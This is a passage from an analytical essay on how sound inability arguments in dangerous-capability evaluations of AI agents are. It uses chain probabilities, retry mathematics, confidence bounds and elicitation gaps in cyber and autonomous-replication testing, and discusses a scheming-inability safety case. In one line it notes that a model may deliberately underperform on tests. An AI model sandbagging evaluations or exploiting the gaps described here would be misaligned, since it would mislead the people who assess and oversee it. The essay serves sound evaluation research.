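An evaluator might call a part necessary because the definition of the whole includes it, because physics or logic requires it, or because everyone who has completed the task so far has used it.

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, gives an early definition of autonomous replication from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The definition requires a system to do everything on a short list, including making money, so a system that can't make money doesn't fully meet it. But that system might still be able to spread copies of itself across the internet if a criminal paid its bills. Failing to meet the definition therefore doesn't show that a system can't cause the harm that made people worry about replication.

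Kinniment and colleagues anticipated one version of this problem. Their definition does not require a system to be able to steal its own *weights*, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, because someone else might leak or steal them. If it did, a system could fail the definition for lacking an ability it would not need.

A part can be necessary because it is physically or logically required. For example, anyone copying a company's records has to get access to the data in some form, whether from the company's computers, a backup or a photograph of a screen. This is a stronger ground for necessity because it doesn't depend on a list of known routes. But requirements like this usually describe something that has to happen, not a skill the system has to have.

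The difference matters in the dispute over a safety case in which DeepMind assumed that a model would need situational awareness to obtain certain information and access. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that a model without this awareness might still get them from its environment, through leaked credentials, privileged accounts or tools with overly broad permissions. Access may well be necessary for the harm, but situational awareness is only one way of getting it.

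Physical requirements also depend on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system, because something outside the boundary may be able to replace a part that seems necessary. The valve is necessary in the diagram of the cooling system, but a fire engine might be able to pump water in from outside. Similarly, an attack over the internet may have to get past a company's firewall, but an employee could carry the data out on a memory stick. Vesely and colleagues call the choice of boundary vital because it determines how comprehensive the analysis is.

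Security researchers base their lists of tactics and skills mostly on past attacks, nearly all of them by people. If every successful attacker used a certain skill, it is reasonable to suspect that the skill is necessary, though it may only have been the easiest way for a person to do the job. For example, a person usually needs to know the combination to open a four-digit bicycle lock, because trying all ten thousand possibilities would take hours, but a machine that could try them all in a minute would not.

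*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* records several objections of this kind. Its researchers imagined a robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent and reused DeepMind's argument to help justify it. They noted that the agent might try many configurations by brute force without understanding them, which would weaken the claim that it needed situational awareness. It might also act faster than its overseers could respond, and so would not need stealth, or it might use a strategy that no human would. They rated the speed objection "high" and the brute-force objection "moderate", and resolved neither.

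People raised these objections while thinking through a fictional case, not after watching an AI system cause harm, so the objections show that induction from human cases could fail but not how often it does. Expert opinion does not settle the matter either. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found that the evidence did not support the claim that experts agree on how much situational awareness a system would need to cause severe harm.

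Some evidence suggests that AI systems find routes that people overlook. In an experiment by the AI Security Institute, a model found a chain of five independent steps that would let an ordinary user of a computer system reach other users' data. Finding it cost less than £150. The institute's engineers could follow the route but found it unintuitive, and thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

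This is a good reason to doubt that a list from a routine review is complete. It is weaker evidence against any particular claim that a part is necessary, because a forgotten route matters only if it avoids that part. For example, the route in this experiment still involved moving from one part of the system to another, so it would not have undermined a claim that such an attack requires that ability.

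### How much an unlisted route can hide

A missing part can sometimes show that a system is incapable, even though nobody can list every route, because some requirements plausibly hold on every route. For example, a system that can't carry out more than two commands in a row without losing track of what it is doing would fail at every known way of breaking into a well-defended network unaided. It is hard to imagine an unknown way simple enough for it.

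The abilities most likely to be necessary on every route to the composite capability are basic ones, which capable systems are least likely to lack. A capable system is more likely to lack a specialised skill, such as exploiting an unusual kind of flaw, and there are usually ways to do without such a skill. So this defence of the necessity premise works best for weak systems, which evaluators have the least reason to worry about.

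Testing the easiest harmful scenarios, as Goemans and colleagues advise, helps narrow down which unlisted attacks could be a concern, even though nobody knows what those attacks are. If a system fails the easiest attack on the list, an unlisted attack is a concern only if it is easier still for that system. If the system fails by a wide margin, the unlisted attack would have to be much easier.

It is fairly persuasive for common kinds of crime. Criminals have had years, and a strong financial motive, to look for easy ways to steal data, and defenders have records of many of the methods they found. Everyone could have missed a very easy method, but that is unlikely. Still, the PGP example shows that overlooked routes may be easier than the one people worry about.

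The argument is less persuasive for an AI system acting on its own, because tasks that are harder for people may be easier for the system, as the Gemini model's results suggested. The system might fail the attack that experts consider easiest but succeed at an unlisted one that they would consider harder. Evaluators could reduce this problem by ordering the scenarios by how AI systems perform on them, but they would still have to assume that the order holds for untested scenarios.

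Kinniment and colleagues' argument for inability also depends on the tested tasks being easier than autonomous replication. They chose twelve tasks that they considered easier, ranging from finding a password in a computer's files to obtaining a student's login details with a deceptive email. (The student had consented, and the researchers intercepted the emails.) They were fairly confident that a system able to replicate in the real world could solve most or all of the tasks. Their four agents, built from GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, could complete only the easiest ones, so the researchers concluded that the agents were far from being able to replicate.

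This approach works even if no single task is a necessary part of the whole. "Most or all" allows for a capable system that fails one or two tasks, so a single failure is weak evidence that a system lacks the composite capability, but failure on most of the tasks is good evidence. Kinniment and colleagues also chose tasks with different kinds of obstacle, so that a single improvement would be less likely to raise all the scores. But they warned that their results applied only to the agents they had built, not to every agent that someone could build from the same models.

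Goemans and colleagues accept that it often remains unclear whether a developer has found all the relevant risk models, and they describe this kind of uncertainty as perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases. They also point out that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks on which the system does badly. The same pressure could affect which parts they call necessary. If a system passes nine component tests and fails the tenth, a developer that wants to release it has an incentive to then argue that the tenth component was necessary. Evaluators could guard against this by stating which part they consider necessary, and why, before they run any tests.

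Evaluators could directly test whether a component is necessary by asking skilled attackers to complete the task without it. If anyone succeeds, the component is not necessary. If everyone fails after a serious effort, this supports the claim that it is necessary, but the test mainly covers methods that people would think of. Giving AI systems the same challenge would help to cover the others.

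## When a part is possessed only to a degree

A system might find a usable software flaw in one attempt out of a hundred. An analyst using path sets and cut sets must count that ability as either present or absent, and neither is quite right. A 1% success rate is nearly useless to an attacker who has one chance, but it may be enough for one who can try several hundred times.

### The chain formula

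Suppose a task W has n stages, and let S1 mean success at the first stage, S2 success at the second, and so on. The probability of completing the task is the product of each stage's probability given success at the stages before it:

P(W) = P(S1) × P(S2 | S1) × P(S3 | S1, S2) × … × P(Sn | S1, …, Sn−1)

The vertical bar means "given". The condition matters because how a system completes one stage can affect its chances at the next. For example, an intruder who broke into a network clumsily may find it harder to stay hidden than one who starts inside with no traces of a break-in, as a system usually does in a component test.

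The product equals the probability of completing the task only if the stages have a fixed order, no other route leads to the goal, and a failure at any stage ends the attempt. Cooking rarely meets these conditions. Someone who burns the onions can fry some more or leave them out, so multiplying the chances of getting each step right the first time would underestimate the chance of finishing the meal. Other routes and second chances only add ways to succeed, so the true probability is at least as high as the product when they exist.

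Suppose a cyberattack has ten stages. A system succeeds at each of nine stages 90% of the time and at the tenth 1% of the time. The chance that a single run succeeds is 0.9⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.4%. An evaluator might reasonably describe this system as lacking the tenth component. But if someone runs it 500 times and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0039)⁵⁰⁰, or about 86%.

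The attacker may not need to repeat the whole attack. If the system can retry the weak stage up to 200 times, and can see when it has succeeded, its chance of getting through that stage is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A single run then succeeds about 34% of the time. More retries of the weak stage would not raise this above 39%, because the system still has to get through the other nine stages.

### When retries are available

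A thief who finds a bank card has a poor chance of guessing the four-digit PIN, because the cash machine keeps the card after three wrong guesses. If the machine allowed unlimited guesses, the same thief would eventually get the money without being any more skilled.

In a cyberattack, a failed attempt may alert a defender, who can then close the route or remove the intruder. Suppose each failure at the weak stage has a 10% chance of ending the attack this way, and the system keeps trying until it succeeds or is stopped. Its chance of getting through that stage is 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.99 × 0.9), or about 9%, and its chance of completing the attack is about 3.6%. If every failure ends the attack, the chance of completing it falls back to 0.4%.

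If the target runs widely available software, an attacker can avoid some of this risk by installing a copy and letting the system fail on it in private. Scaffolds can also supply the retries. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that saves the state of an agent and its environment, so the agent can return to an earlier point and try again with what it learned. This raised success rates on long engineering tasks. It works only in an environment the software controls, so an attacker could use it on the copy but not on the victim's network.

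The system also has to know when it has succeeded. A login page shows at once whether a password is right, but someone who sends a deceptive email may wait days for a result. Without a visible sign of success, the system would have to continue each attempt through the later stages to find out whether it worked, which is much more like repeating the whole attack.

Current agents depend heavily on signs that something has gone wrong. *ASIWorld* (2026), a test in a simulated survival world, found that most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, though often after a lot of trial and error. They struggled more with long sequences of steps when no error message prompted them. Agents may also ignore the evidence they have. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model analyse 95 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents. In 72% of them, the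 record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample contained only failures, it doesn't show how often agents notice their mistakes in time.

Finally, retries help less if they all fail for the same reason. A system with a 1% success rate might have a 1% chance against every target, or it might always succeed against one target in a hundred and never against the rest. In the second case, 200 attempts on the same target are no better than one. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that suggests real results lie between these extremes. In data from METR, a model's repeated runs at the same task either all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

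A low chance of success against each company offers little protection from a criminal who doesn't care which company they rob. If the companies' weaknesses are unrelated, a criminal who tries 500 companies once each still has about an 86% chance of at least one success. The low chance offers much more protection to a particular company, such as a power supplier that a hostile state wants to disable.

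### Estimating the whole from its stages

If a system rarely completes a task, measuring its success rate by running the whole task takes many runs. In the ten-stage example, evaluators would need about 258 runs on average to see one success. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong and colleagues, 2024) proposes two methods for estimating the rate with fewer runs. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) explains and tests both.

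The *milestone method* applies the chain formula directly. Evaluators divide the task into milestones and start the system at each one as if it had already completed the earlier ones. The starting point can come from a solution written by a person or from one of the system's own successful attempts. They then estimate the system's success rate at each milestone and multiply these rates.

If the conditions of the chain formula hold, testing each stage separately gives a more precise estimate of the overall success rate for the same number of trials. Suppose a task has two stages and the system succeeds at each 10% of the time, so it completes the task 1% of the time. A hundred full runs would have a 37% chance of including no successes, whereas a hundred trials of each stage would produce about ten successes at each.

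*Expert best-of-N* is for tasks where the system gets stuck even at a single milestone. At each step, the system generates N possible actions, and the evaluators rank them by the probability the model assigned to them. A human expert picks the first action on the list that seems likely to make progress. If that action is in position i, the evaluators multiply their estimate of the system's chance of succeeding alone by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The multiplier shrinks down the list because choosing a lower-ranked action gives the system more help.

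Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on ten tasks, four of them adapted from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 could complete the tasks at least occasionally, so they could compare each estimate with the actual success rate over 100 full runs. They also ran 100 trials of each milestone. One way of grading the full runs required the right answer at every milestone in the right order, and the other checked only the final answer. The results for five of the tasks are below.

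| Task | Success rate, every milestone required | Success rate, final answer only | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program, run it and modify it again | 1% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Debug a script and use its output | 30% | 40% | 36% | 5% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 58% | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Solve puzzles to find a series of files | 46% | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
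| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |

When the researchers required every milestone, the true rate fell outside the milestone method's 97.5% confidence interval for only one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and each time it was higher than the method had predicted.

This happened because the milestone method counts a success only when every milestone is submitted correctly and in order. In the freon task, 33 of the 100 runs reached the right final answer without doing this. They may have taken another route, or made a mistake and recovered from it. Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which each step depended on the last, and they expect the bias to be worse in more open-ended work, such as debugging a large program, where there may be several sensible places to start.

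The bias in expert best-of-N comes from its formula. If nearly every action the system suggests would make progress, the step should hardly reduce the estimate, but the formula cuts it by at least half. In the doubling task, the models almost always succeeded, but eight steps at 1/2 each give an estimate of 0.4%. Højmark and colleagues also point out that anyone could lower the estimate for an easy task by adding trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", until it matched the estimate for a hard one. Since the two tasks would have the same score but very different success rates, no recalculation could turn the score into a reliable probability.

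Both methods are therefore most likely to err by underestimating a system's capability, which is the dangerous kind of error for an inability argument. The first task in the table is closest to the cases the methods are meant for, because success was rare. The models completed it in 3 of 100 runs, a rate about thirty times the milestone estimate, though with so few successes the true ratio could be quite different. Højmark and colleagues suggest borrowing better methods from the statistics of rare events, but they did not test any.

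### Longer tasks and the half-life model

Evaluators may also want to predict how a system would do at a task longer than any they have tested. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task at which an AI agent succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that success falls as tasks get longer because an agent has a constant chance of failing, called the *hazard rate*, during each minute that the task would take a person.

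A constant hazard rate gives each agent a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The model predicts that an agent will succeed 80% of the time at tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% of the time at tasks about a seventieth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%. That ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted third given the noise in the data.

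The model is the chain formula with many small stages. Ord suggested that longer tasks have more subtasks and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task. If so, the agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. He presented a constant failure rate as a reasonable starting point but warned that it might not hold for other kinds of tasks.

Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a more flexible curve, in which the probability of completing a task of length t is 2 to the power −(t/h)ᵏ, where h is the half-success length. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

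The value of k makes a large difference for long tasks. If an agent completes half of one-hour tasks, the constant-rate model gives it a 0.1% chance of completing a ten-hour task, while a model with k at 0.6 gives it about 6%. If the second model is right, an evaluator who used the constant-rate model to argue that a ten-hour attack was out of reach would underestimate the agent's chance of success by a factor of more than sixty. Ord also notes that METR's curve fits the data about as well as the new one but gives very different predictions for very short and very long tasks, so any such extrapolation is uncertain.

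Zhao argues that these curves can't show whether the hazard rate falls within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curves. Suppose an agent completes 90% of easy one-hour tasks and 10% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each and a constant hazard rate within each type. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks overall. At two hours it completes 81% of the easy tasks and 1% of the hard ones, which is 41% overall. A single constant rate across all tasks would give 25%, so the hazard rate appears to fall even though it is constant within every task.

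Repeated runs can help distinguish between these explanations. In the same example, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is 41%, the same as for one run of a two-hour task, as expected if the hazard rate is constant. If the rate fell during a task, one two-hour run would be more likely to succeed than two one-hour runs would be to both succeed. If the rate rose, the two-hour run would be less likely to succeed.

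Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. The results suggested a rising rate for all five of the most capable models in METR's earlier data release. In the later release, they suggested a rising rate for three of the five models for which Zhao could compare runs from separate batches, and for none when the analysis included only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The test also depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm, such as that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same among longer tasks as among shorter ones. Even if the results are right, the rate may rise because difficulty for an AI agent grows faster than the time a person needs.

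The reason for an agent's low success rate affects how much repeated attempts would help. If the agent has a 6% chance at every ten-hour task, at least one of fifty independent attempts at the same task would probably succeed. If it reliably completes a few of those tasks and always fails the others, fifty attempts at one task would add little.

### Whether errors are independent

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a version of the chain formula in which every step has the same probability of success, p. The number of steps a system can complete with probability s is then ln(s)/ln(p). For an even chance of success, that is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and about 693 at 99.9%. On a component test with a hundred items, a system would probably make an error or two at 99% accuracy and none at 99.9%, so a difference of a point or two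 in a component score can mean a tenfold difference in the length of task the system can complete.

Sinha and colleagues use the formula only as an illustration, because it treats errors as independent and impossible to correct. To see what happens in practice, they gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

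Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers varied the number of mistakes in the record of earlier turns, and the model made more mistakes when the record contained more. Errors were therefore not independent, so a component test that always starts from a clean record would overestimate how well such a model performs late in a long task.

The effect disappeared in the Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering. In a related test that had models add up many numbers in a single turn, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy. Models have improved since 2025, so these numbers are a poor guide to current systems' abilities. But the experiment shows that changing how a model works can remove a source of failure from every stage at once.

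### Whether agents recover

Agents recover from many of their errors, though how many depends on the task and on what counts as recovery. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors from 1,259 attempts at computer and web tasks. Without outside help, the agents recovered from 55% of errors in the computer tasks and 33% in the web tasks, typically within two or three steps. In the computer tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 66%. Weaker models may do much worse. *ReflectPO* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, a small model, corrected only 19% of its faulty steps on a different set of tasks.

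Duan and colleagues report that agents completed the task in 60% of runs where they recovered from every error and in 21% of runs where they recovered from none, so some unrecovered errors did not prevent success. Easier tasks may allow both more recovery and more success, so the difference between the two rates doesn't show how much recovery itself helped.

Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, found much lower rates. They collected 129 mistakes from agents' own work and had models take over from the restored state just after each one. The best model fully recovered 16% of the time, or 27% when the researchers gave it a plan for repairing the damage. But full recovery required completing the task, leaving other data intact and, in conversations with a user, admitting the mistake. An attacker's agent wouldn't need to admit its mistakes, and might not need to clean up after them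 either. In one set of tasks, 40 of the 84 successful runs left the original error in place.

Dokme and colleagues proved that 15 of the 129 errors were impossible to correct with the actions available, and for another 57 they could neither find a fix nor rule one out. The chain formula is most accurate for stages where an uncorrectable mistake ends the attempt. If the system can notice a mistake and try again, the relevant probability is its chance of eventually completing the stage.

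### What "lacks the part" has to mean

In an inability argument, a system lacks a component if its success rate at that component is too low for the whole task to be feasible within the available number of attempts. This threshold is the level t in the absence premise, and it depends on the attacker's opportunities and on how well the system does at the rest of the task.

Suppose an evaluator wants the chance of a successful attack to stay below 0.1%, Clymer and colleagues' example figure for catastrophe. If the other nine stages of the ten-stage attack are at 90%, the required levels are as follows.

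| Opportunities | Chance of at least one successful attack if the weak stage is at 1% | Level the weak stage must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| One run, no retries | 0.4% | 0.26% |
| One run, unlimited retries, each failure has a 10% chance of ending the attack | 3.6% | 0.026% |
| One run, up to 200 retries with a visible sign of success | 34% | 0.0013% |
| 500 independent runs, no retries | 86% | 0.0005% |

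This system's 1% success rate on the component test is too high in every row, so it does not lack the component in the sense the argument requires. The maximum acceptable rate is about 500 times lower in the last row than in the first.

Improvements at other stages also lower the required level. If the system's success rate at each of the other nine stages rose from 90% to 99%, its chance of completing the attack in one run would more than double, to 0.9%, without any improvement at the weak stage. An evaluator who set t before the improvement would need to lower it.

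The number of attempts is often the hardest of these figures to estimate, because it depends on the attacker's budget and patience and on how quickly defenders respond. Assuming a single attempt may be reasonable for a closely watched target. But if thousands of people can cheaply run a model against millions of targets, the level may have to be far lower than a hundred-item test could measure.

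## Whether a failed test shows that the part is missing

A system that fails a component test twenty times in a row may still have a success rate well above zero. If its rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is exactly 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were above the bound, the system would have succeeded at least once in more than 95% of tests of that length.

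| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,150 | 0.26% |
| 600,000 | 0.0005% |

The last two rows match the levels that the weak stage of the ten-stage attack had to stay below, for one run without retries and for 500 runs. Nobody is likely to run a component test 600,000 times.

Real evaluations often use few runs, like the cases near the top of the table. The AI Security Institute (AISI) charts capture-the-flag results averaged over ten runs for older models and five for models from GPT-5 onwards. A model that fails a challenge in all five runs could still have a 45% success rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes tests in simulated networks, where a model passes a scenario if at least one of 16 trials succeeds. A model with a 1% chance of success per trial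 would fail such a scenario 85% of the time.

The bound also applies only to tasks like those in the sample. Three hundred failures at one challenge limit the success rate at that challenge but provide little evidence about the next one. To draw a conclusion about the component in general, an evaluator needs many different challenges, not just more runs of the same few. If a system either always solves a given challenge or never does, 15 failed runs at each of 20 challenges count as only 20 trials, and the bound is 14% instead of 1%. METR's data suggest that this is often nearly true, since repeated runs mostly all succeeded or all failed. Even a large random sample from a benchmark represents only that benchmark, whereas an attacker can look for the targets that the system handles best.

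A failed test may also reflect how the evaluators ran the system. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that doesn't explain how the capability was elicited is a claim about a testing configuration. Running more trials makes evaluators more certain that the system fails in that configuration, but it might still succeed in another.

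### Failures that have another cause

A student who knows the material may fail an exam because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use this example in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* to separate performance, which is how well a system does on a test, from competence, which is its capacity to meet the standard under ideal conditions. They think researchers are quick to doubt that a language model's good performance shows competence, but slow to doubt that bad performance shows a lack of it. For an inability argument, "ideal conditions" is a little too generous, because the relevant conditions are those that an attacker, or the system itself, could realistically bring about.

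A test of one component often requires another as well. Webb and colleagues found that language models could match average human performance on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse, which they took as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in a list, which the models did badly unless they could run code. If they are right, the lower scores reflected a weakness in counting. Millière and Rathkopf point out that the extra demand is easy to miss because people meet it with little effort.

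They also describe failures caused by interference inside the model. Researchers trained a small network to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network developed a method that works for any such sum, but it kept getting new sums wrong until further training removed the answers it had memorised. A test during that period would have missed an ability the network already had.

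The test may also leave out something the system would have in real use. OpenAI designed its Firewall Evasion network scenario for a model that can browse the web, because the main route depends on a vulnerability from 2025, but ran it without browsing. GPT-5.3-Codex found the vulnerability anyway by probing the service, but two earlier models failed. An attacker's system could probably read about the vulnerability, and these failures don't show whether the earlier models could have exploited it after doing so.

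Sometimes an agent fails a test because the task itself is broken. METR, formerly ARC Evals, lists examples in its 2024 guidelines on elicitation: the automatic scorer is wrong, a file is missing, the instructions are ambiguous, or a website blocks the agent because it behaves like a bot. Erratic scores can be a sign of a broken task. If an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task, the task may have two plausible readings, or something may be crashing.

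A model may also fail a test because it refuses to answer. On OpenAI's multiple-choice test of the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, GPT-5.2-thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI says this explains an apparent dip in GPT-5.2-thinking's score. It therefore counts refusals and limited answers as successes when judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

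Suppose a model refuses 30% of the questions and gets 80% of the others right. Its score is 56% if refusals count as failures, 80% if the evaluator discards them, as Harding and Sharadin recommend, and 86% if they count as successes. The 80% figure is probably the best estimate, unless the model refuses the questions it would have found hardest. But someone arguing that the model lacks the knowledge should use 86%, because it is the highest score the model could have got. Counting refusals as successes works less well for long tasks. If an agent refuses at the first of thirty steps, counting the run as a success is cautious but uninformative. It would be better to train the agent a little so that it doesn't refuse, then run the task again.

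Finally, a model may deliberately underperform, in which case its score reflects what it is trying to do and not what it can do.

ARC Evals recommends sorting failures by how easily someone could fix them. *Spurious* failures, such as refusals and software bugs, have a simple fix that works on almost any task, so evaluators should fix them or count the run as a success. *Real* failures, such as reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. *Tradeoffs* fall between the two, because a fix for one kind of task may cause problems on others. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of budget. ARC Evals lets evaluators either correct tradeoffs during the test or try to fix them beforehand and accept the failures that remain. Correcting them during the test is more cautious and seems right for a claim about one dangerous component, since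 an attacker who wants the agent for one job doesn't mind making it worse at other tasks.

ARC Evals based these categories on experience and says it has not confirmed them experimentally. Whether a failure is classed as spurious or real also depends partly on how hard the evaluators have looked for a fix, since a failure with "no obvious fix" may turn out to have one.

### How much elicitation can raise a score

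*Inference compute* is the computing power a model uses while working on a task. Evaluators often limit it by capping the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested models with much higher caps. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, with five attempts per task in each of two conditions. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and software summarised their earlier work when it became too long. The conditions differed in whether the models were told if each answer was right.

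| Benchmark | Usual token budget (upper end) | Expanded budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 percentage points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 percentage points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 percentage points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 percentage points |
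| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

A larger budget sometimes improves results a lot and sometimes hardly at all. Results on the two software benchmarks improved little, possibly because their budgets were already generous. The spread around the gains in mathematics and expert questions was nearly as large as the gains, and the mathematics result comes from only 12 problems.

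The cyber results are the most relevant to an inability argument and the least reassuring. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed ten models' attempts at 71 capture-the-flag challenges, with a cap of 50 million tokens, twenty times the limit in the AISI charts. All ten models were still improving at the cap, so the scores don't show where performance would level off. A model that failed a challenge at 50 million tokens might have solved it at 100 million.

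The scoring behind these results was generous. On most of the benchmarks, an attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When the researchers scored only the first or last submission in the condition without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. In the cyber tasks, the models learned whether they had succeeded, which is fair for attacks where success is obvious, such as getting into an account, but too generous for others. However, the researchers used the same simple methods throughout, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

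Changes to the scaffold have produced larger gaps. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) gives several examples. Success rates on a benchmark from Meta had been 5% for one class of memory errors and 24% for another. A project at Google raised these to 100% and 76% with what Petrov and Volkov call straightforward changes to the agent. On InterCode-CTF, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, earlier work had reported at most 40% with GPT-4o, and another team reached 92% after five weeks of elicitation.

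Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research ran into the problem themselves. At a competition in March 2025, their agent built on Claude Code solved 19 of 20 challenges. At a second competition that month, a similar agent solved 5 of 62, while the best AI team solved 20. About two thirds of the challenges in the second competition required interacting with other machines, and they attribute their poor result to software that wasn't built for this. Someone who saw only the second score might have concluded that the model was bad at hacking.

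More development time doesn't reliably produce better results, either. In the first competition, one team spent about 500 hours developing its agent and another spent 17, and both solved 19 challenges. An evaluator can't assume that a few weeks of in-house work is enough to elicit a capability, or that an attacker would need longer.

In these cases someone found a large gap, and a second team that tried and gained nothing would be less likely to attract attention. Five weeks of work on one public benchmark may also produce an agent that is good mainly at that benchmark. So the figures show how large the gap can be, but they are a poor guide to the average gap.

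*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) examines how much an attacker could improve an agent with little computing power. The researchers started with an agent that solved 58% of a held-out set of InterCode-CTF challenges on a single attempt. They compared several ways of using eight hours on an H100, a chip widely used for AI, including self-training, in which a model learns from its own output. They found a significant improvement within that limit, particularly in environments that don't carry the effects of earlier actions forward. This bears on the claim, in the standard inability argument, that fine-tuning has already brought out whatever a system can do. If eight hours on one chip makes a noticeable difference, evaluators who did no training of their own have left untested an improvement that an attacker could easily make.

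### Succeeding at the whole and failing the part

Sometimes a system completes a task but fails a test of something the task seems to require. West and colleagues (2023) studied an early case of this in *The Generative AI Paradox*. They had people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do the same language tasks in two ways, by writing an answer and by picking the right one from a list. On 10 of 13 datasets, at least one model beat people at writing but lost to them at picking. In a news task, GPT-4 always chose the right summary when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

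West and colleagues also asked models questions about the models' own output. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the friends had sketched only one design. People answered questions about this output better than the models did. The researchers assumed, without testing it, that people can answer simple questions about their own writing. The assumption is plausible, but leaving it untested weakens the comparison.

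People usually find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, so a list of components based on human experience might include recognition as a prerequisite for writing, which would have been wrong for these models.

A similar gap appeared in models stronger than GPT-4. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, collected 324 incorrect solutions to programming-contest problems and asked models to find an input that would make each solution fail. OpenAI's o3-mini succeeded for less than 10% of them. Giving models a correct solution to compare with made little difference. Yet the researchers estimated that o3-mini could solve about 48% of the same problems from scratch.

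The two figures are not quite comparable. The 48% is an estimate from the model's contest rating. The researchers also chose errors that were hard to find. They threw out any solution that random inputs could break, and the typical remaining solution had passed 17 tests before failing. o3-mini might do much better at finding ordinary bugs. Still, an evaluator who assumed that a model must be able to find subtle errors in other people's programs to write correct ones could have badly underestimated o3-mini's ability to write them.

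One possible explanation for this result is that the system can't find subtle errors but writes code well enough not to need to. The absence premise is then true, but the necessity premise is false, at least for problems of that difficulty. Finding errors might become necessary on longer programs, where a first draft nearly always contains a mistake.

A model may also fail the test because its ability appears only in context. Many people who can type without looking at the keyboard would struggle to list the keys from left to right. Likewise, a model might correct errors in its own half-finished program but do badly when asked to find the errors in an unfamiliar one. In that case, the model has the ability despite failing the test, so the absence premise is false.

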